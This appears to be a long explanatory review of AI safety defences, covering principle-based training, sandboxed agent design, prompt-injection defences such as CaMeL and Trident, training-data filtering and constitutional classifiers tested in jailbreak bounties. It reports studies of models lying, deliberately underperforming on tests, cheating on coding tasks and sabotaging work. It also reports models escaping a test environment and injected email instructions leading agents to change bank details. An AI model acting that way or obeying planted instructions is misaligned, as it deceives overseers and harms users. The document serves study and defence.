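To test how well their safety training generalized, Guan and colleagues limited it in one version of the model to ordinary English requests, with no jailbreaks. They then tested that version on jailbreaks in other languages and in encoded text. It did as well, within the margin of error, as a version whose training had included such material. This is good evidence that the training carried over to unseen forms of attack. It doesn't show that the written policy was responsible, because a model trained on the same requests without the policy might also have handled the jailbreaks.

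OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research applied the method to a different problem in 2025. Bronson Schoen and colleagues wrote a short set of principles against covert behaviour, such as lying to a user or deliberately doing badly on a test, and trained the models o3 and o4-mini to reason about them. In 26 evaluations not used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

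Some of the reduction in covert behaviour on unfamiliar tests, by a factor of about 30, may disappear in real use. After the training, the models more often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that this recognition itself reduced covert behaviour. The main figures also compare each model with itself before the training, so they cannot separate the effect of the principles from that of the examples.

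Experiments that keep the examples the same and change only the stated reason come closer to isolating the effect of that reason. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time. When the requests in the training data explained that the code was for a computer security class, these answers almost disappeared, although the model was still learning to write insecure code.

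Researchers at Anthropic found something similar in November 2025 with models that learned to cheat on programming tasks. The cheating led to other misbehaviour, including sabotage. When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable in that setting, the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, even though the models cheated just as much. Both results support Anthropic's view that what a model learns depends on the apparent reason for a behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. Neither shows whether explaining a refusal makes it harder to get around.

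*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (November 2026) more directly compares two ways of teaching principles. It trained a model to reason about how its answer should follow a given set of principles, and compared it with the open model Olmo-3-7B after standard Constitutional AI training. The reasoning model did better both on principles that had not appeared in its training and on new subject areas. It also gave fewer blunt refusals than models that only received the principles in the prompt, and more often explained a refusal or offered an alternative, which is more useful to an honest person whose request is close to a boundary. Both training methods used written principles, so the result favours reasoning about principles over another way of using them, but cannot show that principles work better than examples.

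In 2023, Sandipan Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic examined how general the principles should be by comparing models trained on a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", with models trained on a more detailed list. The largest models generalised well from the single principle and stopped expressing a desire for power or self-preservation, which the principle did not mention. As in tax law, the general instruction covered cases that nobody had written down, but the detailed list gave finer control over specific kinds of harm.

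An experiment could settle the matter by training two copies of a model on the same requests and final answers, one with explained principles and one without. Attackers would then search for new failures in each, because the ban on the word "purple" showed how misleading a test on stored jailbreaks can be. Until someone publishes such a test on a large current model, the case for principles rests mainly on results about ordinary generalisation and much less on results about determined attackers.

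Principles have certainly not made models immune, since the three Anthropic models that Franco's automated attacks sometimes beat all came out after the constitution.

### Predictability, auditing and users who argue well

A standard makes it harder for people to know what is allowed. Taxpayers face a penalty of up to 60% under the GAAR, yet Tax Adviser complained that the panel's opinions were so alike that they gave little guidance about other kinds of scheme. A company that builds a product on an AI model has a similar problem if it cannot predict which requests the model will refuse, and a new version may treat the same request differently.

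Lawyers reduce this uncertainty with guidance and precedent. Courts considering the GAAR must take account of HMRC's guidance, which contains worked examples, and of the panel's opinion on the scheme. Over time, decided cases give a standard some of the predictability of rules. The Model Spec's sample conversations serve a similar purpose. A developer can also store difficult cases with the answers it wants and check every new model against them. But if the developer trains too heavily on those cases, the model may learn only the cases and lose the benefit of a standard.

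Outsiders also find it harder to check whether a model has followed a standard than whether it has followed a list of prohibitions. A simple program can check an answer for a banned word, but deciding whether an answer was unreasonably harmful takes judgement. Two honest reviewers could report quite different failure rates for the same model. If violations are rare, most of the answers they flag may be acceptable, just as most requests a filter blocks can be harmless.

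Publishing the standard helps to some extent. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar said the constitution made a real contribution to transparency in a field where secrecy is normal. Much of it consists of broad principles, but it defines its terms, ranks its priorities and gives examples, so readers can use it to interpret what Claude does. Shany also thought it could have been more transparent. Outsiders can use a published principle to argue that an answer was wrong, but they can't use it to see how the model reached that answer or how often it gives similar ones.

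The most serious objection to general standards in a system with adversarial users is that attackers can try to argue their way past any rule that requires judgement. If a model gives weight to a person's reasons for asking, an attacker will supply good reasons. The law has the same weakness, since a standard that depends on private facts rewards people for misreporting them. But a court can demand documents, question witnesses and punish lies, and HMRC can recover unpaid tax years later. A chatbot usually has only the attacker's words, must decide within seconds, and cannot take back a dangerous answer. The attacker can also try again with a better story.

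One reply is to judge the request by everyone who might send it. The GAAR works somewhat like this, because it applies an objective test of an arrangement's main purpose, whatever the taxpayer says about it. Claude's constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the response that would be best overall. Suppose 1,000 people tell the same convincing story and one of them is lying. If an answer is worth £10 to each honest person, the total benefit is £9,990. The model should answer if the liar could do £1,000 of damage and refuse if the liar could do £1 million. A more eloquent version of the story doesn't change this calculation unless liars would find it harder to tell.

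The other reply is the fixed prohibition. Under the constitution, Claude should hold to its hard constraints however compelling an argument seems, and may admit that it has no immediate answer. An attacker then gains nothing by arguing about whether a constraint should apply, but can still disguise the request's purpose so that the model does not recognise that a constraint is at stake.

Writing "never" in a document does not guarantee the behaviour either, as the ban on "purple" showed. But a developer can also enforce a clear prohibition from outside the model, for instance with a classifier trained on a written description of what to block. A standard that requires the model to weigh everything about a situation is much harder to enforce this way, because the outside system would need nearly as much judgement as the model it was checking.

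## Can whole classes of failure be removed by design?

A designer can stop attacks that nobody has thought of yet by making the harmful outcome impossible to reach. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to sort its supplier emails and worries that text in one of them will make the agent pay a criminal. A filter would have to recognise every wording that could do this. If the agent cannot make payments, no wording will work, however many people search for one.

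The designer still has to find every route to the harmful outcome. An agent that can't make payments but can edit the list of suppliers' bank accounts could redirect the next payment to a criminal. Designers therefore try to force all access through one small component and check that component thoroughly.

### A core that checks every access

Security specialists call this component a security kernel, and Karger and Schell wanted one for Multics in 1974. It has to check every access, no other program may be able to alter it, and it has to be small enough for people to verify.

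A modern example is seL4, which has about 10,000 lines of code, compared with more than a million in radare2, the hobby project in which AI tools found hundreds of bugs. Mathematicians and programmers have proved that seL4's code does what its specification requires, and a computer has checked the proofs. The proofs also show that a program running on seL4 cannot read or change anything without permission to do so (Alhindi, 2026, *Taming AI Agents with seL4*). They cover only certain configurations, assume that the hardware works, and leave out timing channels, through which a program can learn a secret from how long something takes.

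Permissions on seL4 are called capabilities. A capability is a reference to something, such as a file or another program, together with the right to use it in a certain way. A program can act only through the capabilities it holds, and it cannot forge new ones because the kernel keeps them all in memory that no program can reach.

### Default deny and least privilege

A new program on seL4 holds no capabilities, so it cannot access anything until the designer grants it something. This is default deny, and it means that any case the designer never considered is denied. Least privilege means granting each program only the access it needs for its job. A system can have default deny without least privilege if its designer grants every permission that might be useful.

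Alhindi applied both to a simulated accounts office with five AI agents. The email agent's only tool permission is to read the inbox. It can't make payments because nobody gave it access to the bank, so nobody had to write a rule against it. The bank's functions are also separate, so one agent can approve payments and another can make them, but neither can do both.

Alhindi measured the effect of least privilege with AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent tasks such as paying a bill and plants an attacker's instructions in the data the agent reads. The agent ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small, older model. Attacks succeeded in 48% of 747 runs when the agent could use every function, and in 7% when it could use only the functions each task required. The model made 2,095 calls to forbidden functions, and the kernel blocked all of them.

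Under attack, the agent completed 43% of its tasks when its access was restricted and 46% when it could use everything. Without attacks, it completed 58% and 68%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the comparison without attacks used only 37 tasks, too few to rule out a real drop in performance.

A harsher test replaced the model with a script that attempted everything the attacker's goal required. Of the 248 attacks that worked with full access, 67 still worked with limited access because the user's task needed the same functions, such as a payment function that could pay either a bill or the attacker. Limits set by real designers would probably block fewer attacks, since Alhindi took the permissions from the benchmark's solution to each task, and a designer who doesn't know the task in advance has to grant more.

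Permissions that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. Meta recommends that no agent combine access to untrusted text, access to private data and the ability to take actions. Each of the five accounting agents followed this rule, but they passed text to one another. In 23 of 40 test runs, an instruction planted in a supplier's email reached the coordinating agent, and in seven runs that agent changed the supplier's bank details.

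Alhindi had predicted this from the list of permissions before running the agents. The repair replaced the email agent with a simple program that extracts four facts from each invoice and discards the rest. The instruction then reached no agent in 40 runs. This repair works for invoices because the office needs only a few fixed facts, but it would not help an agent that has to summarise a customer's complaint.

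### Memory-safe languages

The best-measured success of this approach is in ordinary programming. A memory-safety bug makes a program use memory that it shouldn't. For example, a program may set aside room for 100 characters and then copy in 120. The last 20 overwrite whatever comes next, which may be data that controls what the program does. Or a program may keep using memory it has given up, which may already hold something else. The series of Internet Explorer flaws that attackers exploited from 2018 to 2020 was of this second kind.

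In C and C++, programmers have to avoid these mistakes themselves. Rust, a newer language, prevents them in two ways. Its compiler, the tool that turns a programmer's text into a working program, tracks which part of the program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that could use the memory after its owner has given it up. The finished program also checks that a position lies inside a list before reading or writing there, and stops if it doesn't. An attacker may still be able to crash the program, but can't take it over by this route.

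Google started using Rust in its Android operating system as an alternative to C and C++. Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities have declined every year since 2019, according to the security company ThreatDown. The table combines its figures with later ones from The Hacker News (2025) and from Google's own account, Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*:

| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android | Share of all Android vulnerabilities |
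|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | |
| 2024 | fewer than 50 | 24% |
| 2025 | | below 20% |

Google concentrated on new code and did not have to rewrite all the old code first. People slowly find and fix the vulnerabilities in old code, as they did in OpenBSD, but new code normally adds others in their place. Finding and fixing vulnerabilities makes much better progress once programmers stop adding new ones.

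Android contains about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code. One bug is a small basis for an estimate, and people have had much longer to search the older code. But even if the Rust code contained ten more such bugs, its rate would be about 2 per million lines, still more than 400 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

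The one bug was in a part of the code marked "unsafe". Programmers use unsafe blocks for jobs that the compiler can't fully check, such as controlling hardware. These blocks make up about 4% of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines. If they were as faulty as C, they would contain about 200 memory-safety bugs. Google found the one bug before release, and Android's memory allocator, a separate safeguard, would have prevented attackers from exploiting it.

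Switching to Rust also seems to have saved work. According to Vander Stoep, Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and programmers withdraw medium and large Rust changes only about a quarter as often. Better programmers or easier projects could explain some of the difference, although many of the programmers write both languages.

More than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 were not memory-safety bugs, and a memory-safe language can't prevent all of these. The plexus-utils flaw, for example, let attackers write files outside the chosen folder. That library is written in Java, which is also memory-safe, but a compiler can't determine which folder the user meant, or who should be allowed to read a message or approve a payment. The table implies that Android had about 70 of these other vulnerabilities in 2019. If it had 45 memory-safety bugs in 2024, for instance,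 it had about 140 others that year, so there is no sign that the others declined too.

### Why a language model mixes up instructions and data

Database programmers removed another class of failure by separating instructions from data. In SQL injection, a visitor types part of a database command into a form on a website. If the site pastes that text into its own command, the database may carry out the visitor's part too. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. These attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare.

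The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have the same kind of cure as SQL injection, which it resembles. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, explains that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", where a token is a word or a fragment of one. As with Bing Chat, the model receives its maker's instructions and everyone else's text as one sequence and predicts what should follow. Developers can mark a stranger's email as data, but the model still has no separate channel for commands.

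David C therefore advises developers to assume that an attacker can confuse the model, and to use ordinary code to limit what the model can do. One rule is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. If the remaining risk is too high, the job may not suit a language model. The NCSC article also warns against relying on lists of blocked phrases.

An attacker who fails can try again, so a product that catches 95% of attacks may still let a persistent attacker through. Willison, who named prompt injection, is suspicious of products that promise this rate, and in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* he calls 95% a failing grade in web security.

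A model that never obeyed instructions in an email could still do harm by acting on false information in it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the separation of instructions from data an open research problem, and adds that solving it would probably not be enough, because false data can still end up in an agent's actions. An attacker who can't tell the agent to make a payment may still be able to change the account number on an invoice the user wants paid.

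### How CaMeL fixes the plan in advance

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), deals with planted instructions and false data separately. It uses two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line:

1. The planning model reads the user's request and a description of the available tools, but no emails, web pages or files. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python.
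2. The interpreter runs this program. When a step needs a fact from untrusted text, such as the total on an invoice, the interpreter gives the text to the second model.
3. The second model has no tools and can only return a value. The planning model never sees that value.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source, and everything calculated from the value inherits the label.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. It can then block the action or ask the user to confirm it, as TechSpot notes.

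Suppose a user asks the agent to email the total of the latest invoice to an accountant. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox, that instruction will fail because the program contains no such step and the second model can't add one.

If the user asks the agent to pay the invoice, the program does contain a payment, and an attacker could change the account number even though the plan was fixed in advance. But the label shows that the number came from an email, so the policy can block the payment. The policy may still allow smaller harms, such as a false total in the message to the accountant.

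### What the protection costs

Several research teams have rerun CaMeL and agree that it stops nearly all attacks but leaves many tasks unfinished. *Trident* (2026) compared it with an undefended agent on all of AgentDojo. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, used only the banking tasks and compared CaMeL with a version of itself whose policy checks were off. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, ran it on 15 openly available models, most of them small, and averaged the results:

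| Test | Model | Tasks done without the protection | Tasks done with CaMeL | Successful attacks on CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trident* | GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | 42.3% | 0 of 909 |
| *Trident* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.6% | 46.4% | 0 of 909 |
| Garby and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| Garby and colleagues | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Xu and colleagues | 15 open models | 59.4% | 24.9% | 20 of 13,935 |

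Task completion in the table is for runs without an attack. CaMeL cut it by 44% to 58%, even though nobody was attacking.

Small models often cannot write a working program. With one of the 15 open models, CaMeL had no runnable program in 68% of cases. The planning model also has to write code for handling a tool's output before seeing any, so developers need to document the exact format of every output in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, describes this as a modest task that developers do only once for each set of tools.

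The policy checks account for most of the loss in the banking tests. Garby and colleagues examined 144 combinations of task and attack. In 97 of them, a sensible program for the user's task would never contain the steps the attacker needs, so fixing the plan should be enough. The checks matter for the other 47. But even with the checks off, only 1 of 240 attacks succeeded on GPT-5.2 and 4 of 382 on MiMo-v2.5. Against these attacks, the checks stopped the 1% or less that would otherwise have succeeded, but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half.

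That is a poor trade-off if real attackers behave like the benchmark's. But an attacker who knows how the system works would concentrate on the 47 combinations that the plan leaves open, so the checks would prevent far more attacks. The benchmark is also a weak test of newer models, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all 909 attacks with no outside protection. Its resistance came from training, which makes attacks less likely to work but doesn't guarantee protection against ones nobody has tried.

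### Letting untrusted text influence the plan

CaMeL does worst when the user wants the agent to act on what it reads, as in a request to do whatever the caterer asks for in an email, because the planning model has to write the program before the agent opens the email. To study such requests, *Trident* introduced a benchmark of 45 tasks, in 43 of which part of the plan depends on untrusted text. When there was no attack, CaMeL completed 7% to 9% of the tasks. Of all its runs with GPT-4.1, 47% ended because the policy blocked an action that depended on untrusted data but had nothing to do with the attacker.

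Trident, the system the paper is named after, lets a limited amount of information through. One model reads the untrusted text, and the planning model can ask it questions with a fixed set of answers. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice from eight options carries three. If the total is limited to b bits, the attacker can steer the agent into at most 2^b courses of action. A third model, which sees neither the text nor the planner's requests, writes the security policy for the task. The agent must ask the user before doing anything outside that policy, and an administrator's fixed rules apply even to actions the user approves.

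Under attack, Trident completed 54% to 74% of the new tasks, depending on the model, compared with 9% to 10% for CaMeL. Attacks on Trident succeeded 3% to 5% of the time if the user approved every request, and never if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. Trident asked for approval about once per run, so the rate for a real user who clicks "yes" out of habit would be closer to 3% to 5%.

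The limit on information probably contributed little to this result. A typical run used about 24 to 36 bits, enough to pick one of 17 million to 69 billion possible courses of action. The paper attributes the result to the policies, the user's approval and the separation of the models.

CapLite, built by Xu and colleagues, is stricter. It commits to the agent's actions before reading anything, and allows an action only if the user's own request states the recipient, the amount and anything else that determines whom or what the action affects. It also refuses to use any tool it can't classify, which is another example of default deny. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, but even when there was no attack, CapLite completed only 28% of tasks. That figure would be somewhat higher in practice, because the test counted a task as failed whenever CapLite asked the user to confirm something.

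CapLite uses fixed code to write its security rules. Three rival systems instead have the agent's own model write a policy, a plan of permitted steps or a list of constraints, and they let through between 214 and 676 of the same attacks. A model's mistake in a CaMeL program usually only causes the user's task to fail, but a mistake in a policy can let an attacker in.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen need still longer plans, because they can't know in advance what the screen will show. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program with a branch for every situation it could foresee. These programs averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for CaMeL on AgentDojo, and about half of their steps never ran. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of the best unprotected ones. Planted instructions couldn't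 add steps, but false information on the screen could still push the agent into a branch that suited the attacker.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A model that has never learned how to do something dangerous can't reveal it, however cleverly a user asks. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to withhold dangerous information it has already learned. Anyone can download an open-weight model and undo this safety training by training the model further. Earlier methods of making this harder usually failed within a few hundred training steps.

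In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the training data instead. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% to 9% of the data. A gentler version passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Attackers couldn't reword the documents to get around the list, because the developers had already collected them, so the list was a stronger defence than term lists usually are.

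The filtered models did as well as the others on general tests. On the strictest test of knowledge related to biological threats, they did about as well as random guessing. They still resisted gaining this knowledge after 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as models with other safeguards could withstand. Further training on harmless text didn't give them the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the main rival method.

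The protection fails when someone gives the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on scientific abstracts, then gave the models each question along with the abstract containing its answer. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of the filtered topics helped, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text. The researchers point out that anyone who can find the right text could also read it without the model, so the model's help may be limited in such cases.

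These results are encouraging for small models, but they don't show that filtering would work as well for much larger ones. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. The tests also measured factual knowledge related to the danger, not whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The attack of 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, so a determined group could run a much longer one. By 2025 several leading AI companies had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had published exactly what it removed or how it measured the effect.

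Filtering also suits only certain harms. A developer can remove papers about dangerous viruses, because few people need them and the rest of biology remains. But removing everything that helps a model write an insult or a fraudulent email would also remove much of ordinary language.

### Harms that nobody can specify in advance

All these designs require someone to state which outcomes are forbidden. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by 11 researchers whose designs deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". An agent that does one job, such as paying invoices that match an order, can have a short list of permissions, but people who buy a general assistant want it to handle requests its maker never imagined.

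A system cannot enforce a boundary between instructions and untrusted data when the user asks it to follow instructions found in that data. If a user tells an agent to do whatever Jane's email says, and an attacker has altered the email, no policy can reliably distinguish the attacker's instructions from Jane's. Randori, an agent built by Garby and colleagues, completed 65% to 75% of the banking tasks by letting the planning model declare in advance which untrusted data it would rely on. Only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment as instructed in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's creators had treated the same case as outside what their system could prevent.

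Actions may also lack a fixed meaning. A designer can forbid an agent from calling a function named "send money", but an agent that controls a mouse only clicks on points on a screen. The same click could close a window or make a purchase, so Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's policies.

A chatbot's harmful output is often just text. The designer can remove the chatbot's access to payments and files but not its ability to write, and whether a paragraph is dangerous depends on its meaning. CapLite does not protect against an attack meant only to put a certain sentence into the agent's answer. Designers still depend on content-based filters and training to prevent such harms.

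### Faults in the protective code

The code that enforces a limit can itself be wrong. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that makes it harder for prompt injection to send a user's data elsewhere. The setting makes ChatGPT a good deal less useful, because it limits or switches off live web browsing, file downloads and agent mode, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. The security company Check Point still found a flaw that could let an attacker steal chat data while the mode was on. In the desktop app, the victim didn't have to click on anything. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI had fixed the flaw on 18 September.

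Research systems have had similar trouble. Garby and colleagues found faults in CaMeL's tracking code that could let secret data leak or untrusted data count as trusted. Alhindi recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment through a flaw in the program meant to be its only connection to the outside.

A maker can deal with such faults more easily than with jailbreaks, because they are mistakes in a limited amount of ordinary code. The less code the protection relies on, the more likely it is that finding and fixing faults will remove them all.

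If the code is small enough, developers can also prove that it contains no mistakes of a given kind. Garby and colleagues built their agent on an interpreter with computer-checked proofs that it tracks data correctly. The proofs apply only if developers label the sources of data correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool. Even then, the planning model can still treat the wrong file as trustworthy. Alhindi's accounts office ran on a test version of the seL4 kernel that seL4's proofs don't cover. It also relied on a program outside seL4 to relay every message between the agents and the language model.

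## Can filters and training stop attacks nobody has tried yet?

Limiting what a chatbot can access doesn't stop it from writing something dangerous. Developers try to block such text, even in wordings nobody has used before, with a classifier. They describe a forbidden category, generate a very large number of examples on both sides of its boundary, and train the classifier to tell them apart. If it learns the boundary and not just the examples, one update can stop a whole family of attacks.

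### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described a system of this kind that they built at Anthropic. They wanted to stop universal jailbreaks that would give non-experts detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their method has four steps:

1. The developers write a "constitution", which here means a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In the one for chemical weapons, explaining the properties of household chemicals is permitted, and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden.
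2. A model without safety training writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Other programs multiply these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks.
4. The developers train two classifiers on the results and on a pool of ordinary harmless requests. The input classifier reads the user's message. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, and after each token estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate gets too high, the system cuts the answer off.

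The permitted categories are there to limit false positives. Anthropic's shorter public account, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. To cover a new danger, the developers rewrite the list and generate new examples without waiting for attackers to supply them.

Sharma and colleagues also tested what makes a classifier better at recognising unfamiliar attacks. More training data helped, and varying the data in more ways generally helped too. Larger classifiers did better, and larger input classifiers had a smaller drop in accuracy between familiar and new kinds of attack.

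### Thousands of hours of attacks

The first large test was a bug bounty in which 183 active participants had about two months to find a universal jailbreak for a prototype. To win up to $15,000, they had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that the participants spent 4,720 hours trying, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400.

Participants submitted 113 reports, and none contained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail that an unprotected model would give. When answers needed full detail, no participant got more than six across all their attempts.

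However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary requests on Claude.ai, too many for a commercial product. A filter that refused every request would have done even better in the bounty. One participant also appeared to succeed completely, but the researchers traced the result to a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response.

The next version used smaller classifiers and a much longer list of permitted content. The researchers tested it on jailbreaks that used techniques left out of its training:

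| | Without the classifiers | With the classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts that succeeded | 86% | 4.4% |
| Increase in refusals of ordinary requests | | 0.38 percentage points |
| Increase in computing cost | | 23.7% |

The increase in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations was too small to be statistically significant, though it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The drop from 86% to 4.4% is good evidence that the classifiers learned something more general than their examples. But the attacks came from a fixed set, and someone who studies a model can still break it even if it resists every attack in such a set, as happened with the models trained never to write "purple".

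For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a version of Claude guarded by the new classifiers. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic pointed out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them. The challenge therefore measured how long a filter lasts against many attackers when its developer does not respond to them.

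### Reading the question and the answer together

Further testing turned up a weakness in the design. The input classifier judged the question before there was an answer, and the output classifier judged the answer without seeing the question, so they could miss harmful exchanges in which each half looks harmless alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer in the context of the question.

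This made the filter use about 50% more computing power, so the developers split the work into two stages. A classifier that needs little computing power reads everything and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. The first classifier never refuses a request by itself, so its false alarms use some computing time but don't bother the user. The developers can therefore make it very sensitive.

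In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced those numbers. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system decides using a weighted average of the two scores.

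Combining them works better than using either alone, because their mistakes overlap less than those of two ordinary classifiers. The probe can also access the model's internal workings, which the proof about weak filters assumes a filter cannot do.

Cunningham and colleagues had outsiders attack each version. They counted a flaw as high-risk if one attack produced answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give:

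| Version | High-risk flaws | Attempts | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The newest classifiers are clearly cheaper, adding less than 1% to the cost of running a model, compared with about 24% for the older ones. The refusal rates include any correct refusals.

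There is weaker evidence that the final version is also the hardest to break. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk flaw and no universal jailbreak. But if it had been no better than the first version, they would have found 3.7 flaws on average in their 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. Attackers found eight flaws in about 993,000 attempts on the three newer versions combined, less than half the first version's rate, which is better evidence that reading both halves helps.

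Bounty results can also make a system look safer than it is. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version without the probe, but experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that attackers typically find new ways around defences that used to work.

An attack that gets past a filter may also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions. When researchers asked the questions in the formats that two successful attacks required, it scored 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The gap between these two scores worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find a third attack that reduces accuracy less.

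### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

A classifier's developers also have to choose the score at which it starts blocking. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, C the cost of blocking a harmless request, and D the damage from answering a harmful one. Blocking is worthwhile if p × D is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently if p is greater than C/(C + D). If C is £1 and D is £1,000, the filter should block anything with more than about a one-in-1,000 chance of being harmful. If D is £1 million, the threshold falls to about one in a million, and nearly everything the filter blocks will be harmless.

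Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for the requests a classifier blocks even though they are probably harmless. This margin makes jailbreaks harder. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and a plainly harmful one gets 90. If the filter blocks everything above 80, an attacker can get through by disguising the request enough to lower its score by 15 points. If it blocks everything above 40, the same disguise fails, but the filter also blocks every honest request that scores between 40 and 80.

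A jailbreak may also unlock only requests that were blocked as a safety margin and were probably safe to begin with. Anthropic classified the reported jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 this way. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

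Anthropic has an interest in calling a jailbreak minor, especially one that led to the model's withdrawal in June, but others can check the comparison with weaker models. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless coding requests than before. Although the filter had been trained on generated examples, this was an ordinary patch with a common side effect.

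Fable 5 had the widest margin of any Anthropic model up to then, and Anthropic admitted at launch that its safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the filter at first blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Vaccine researchers sometimes have to grow the germ they want to protect people against, so a dangerous request can look much like a useful one. The alternative to blocking so broadly was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while the developers improved the filter.

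In August Anthropic narrowed the margin. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked a range of experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. People can now ask Fable 5 about their lab results or symptoms, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

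Developers can get an improvement like this by raising the score at which the filter blocks, which lets through more harmful requests along with the harmless ones, or by training the classifier to draw a more accurate boundary, which can reduce false positives without losing protection. Anthropic describes the August change as the second kind, and checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. But its announcement doesn't include a figure for harmful requests that get through, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from a better boundary.

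### Training against an automated attacker

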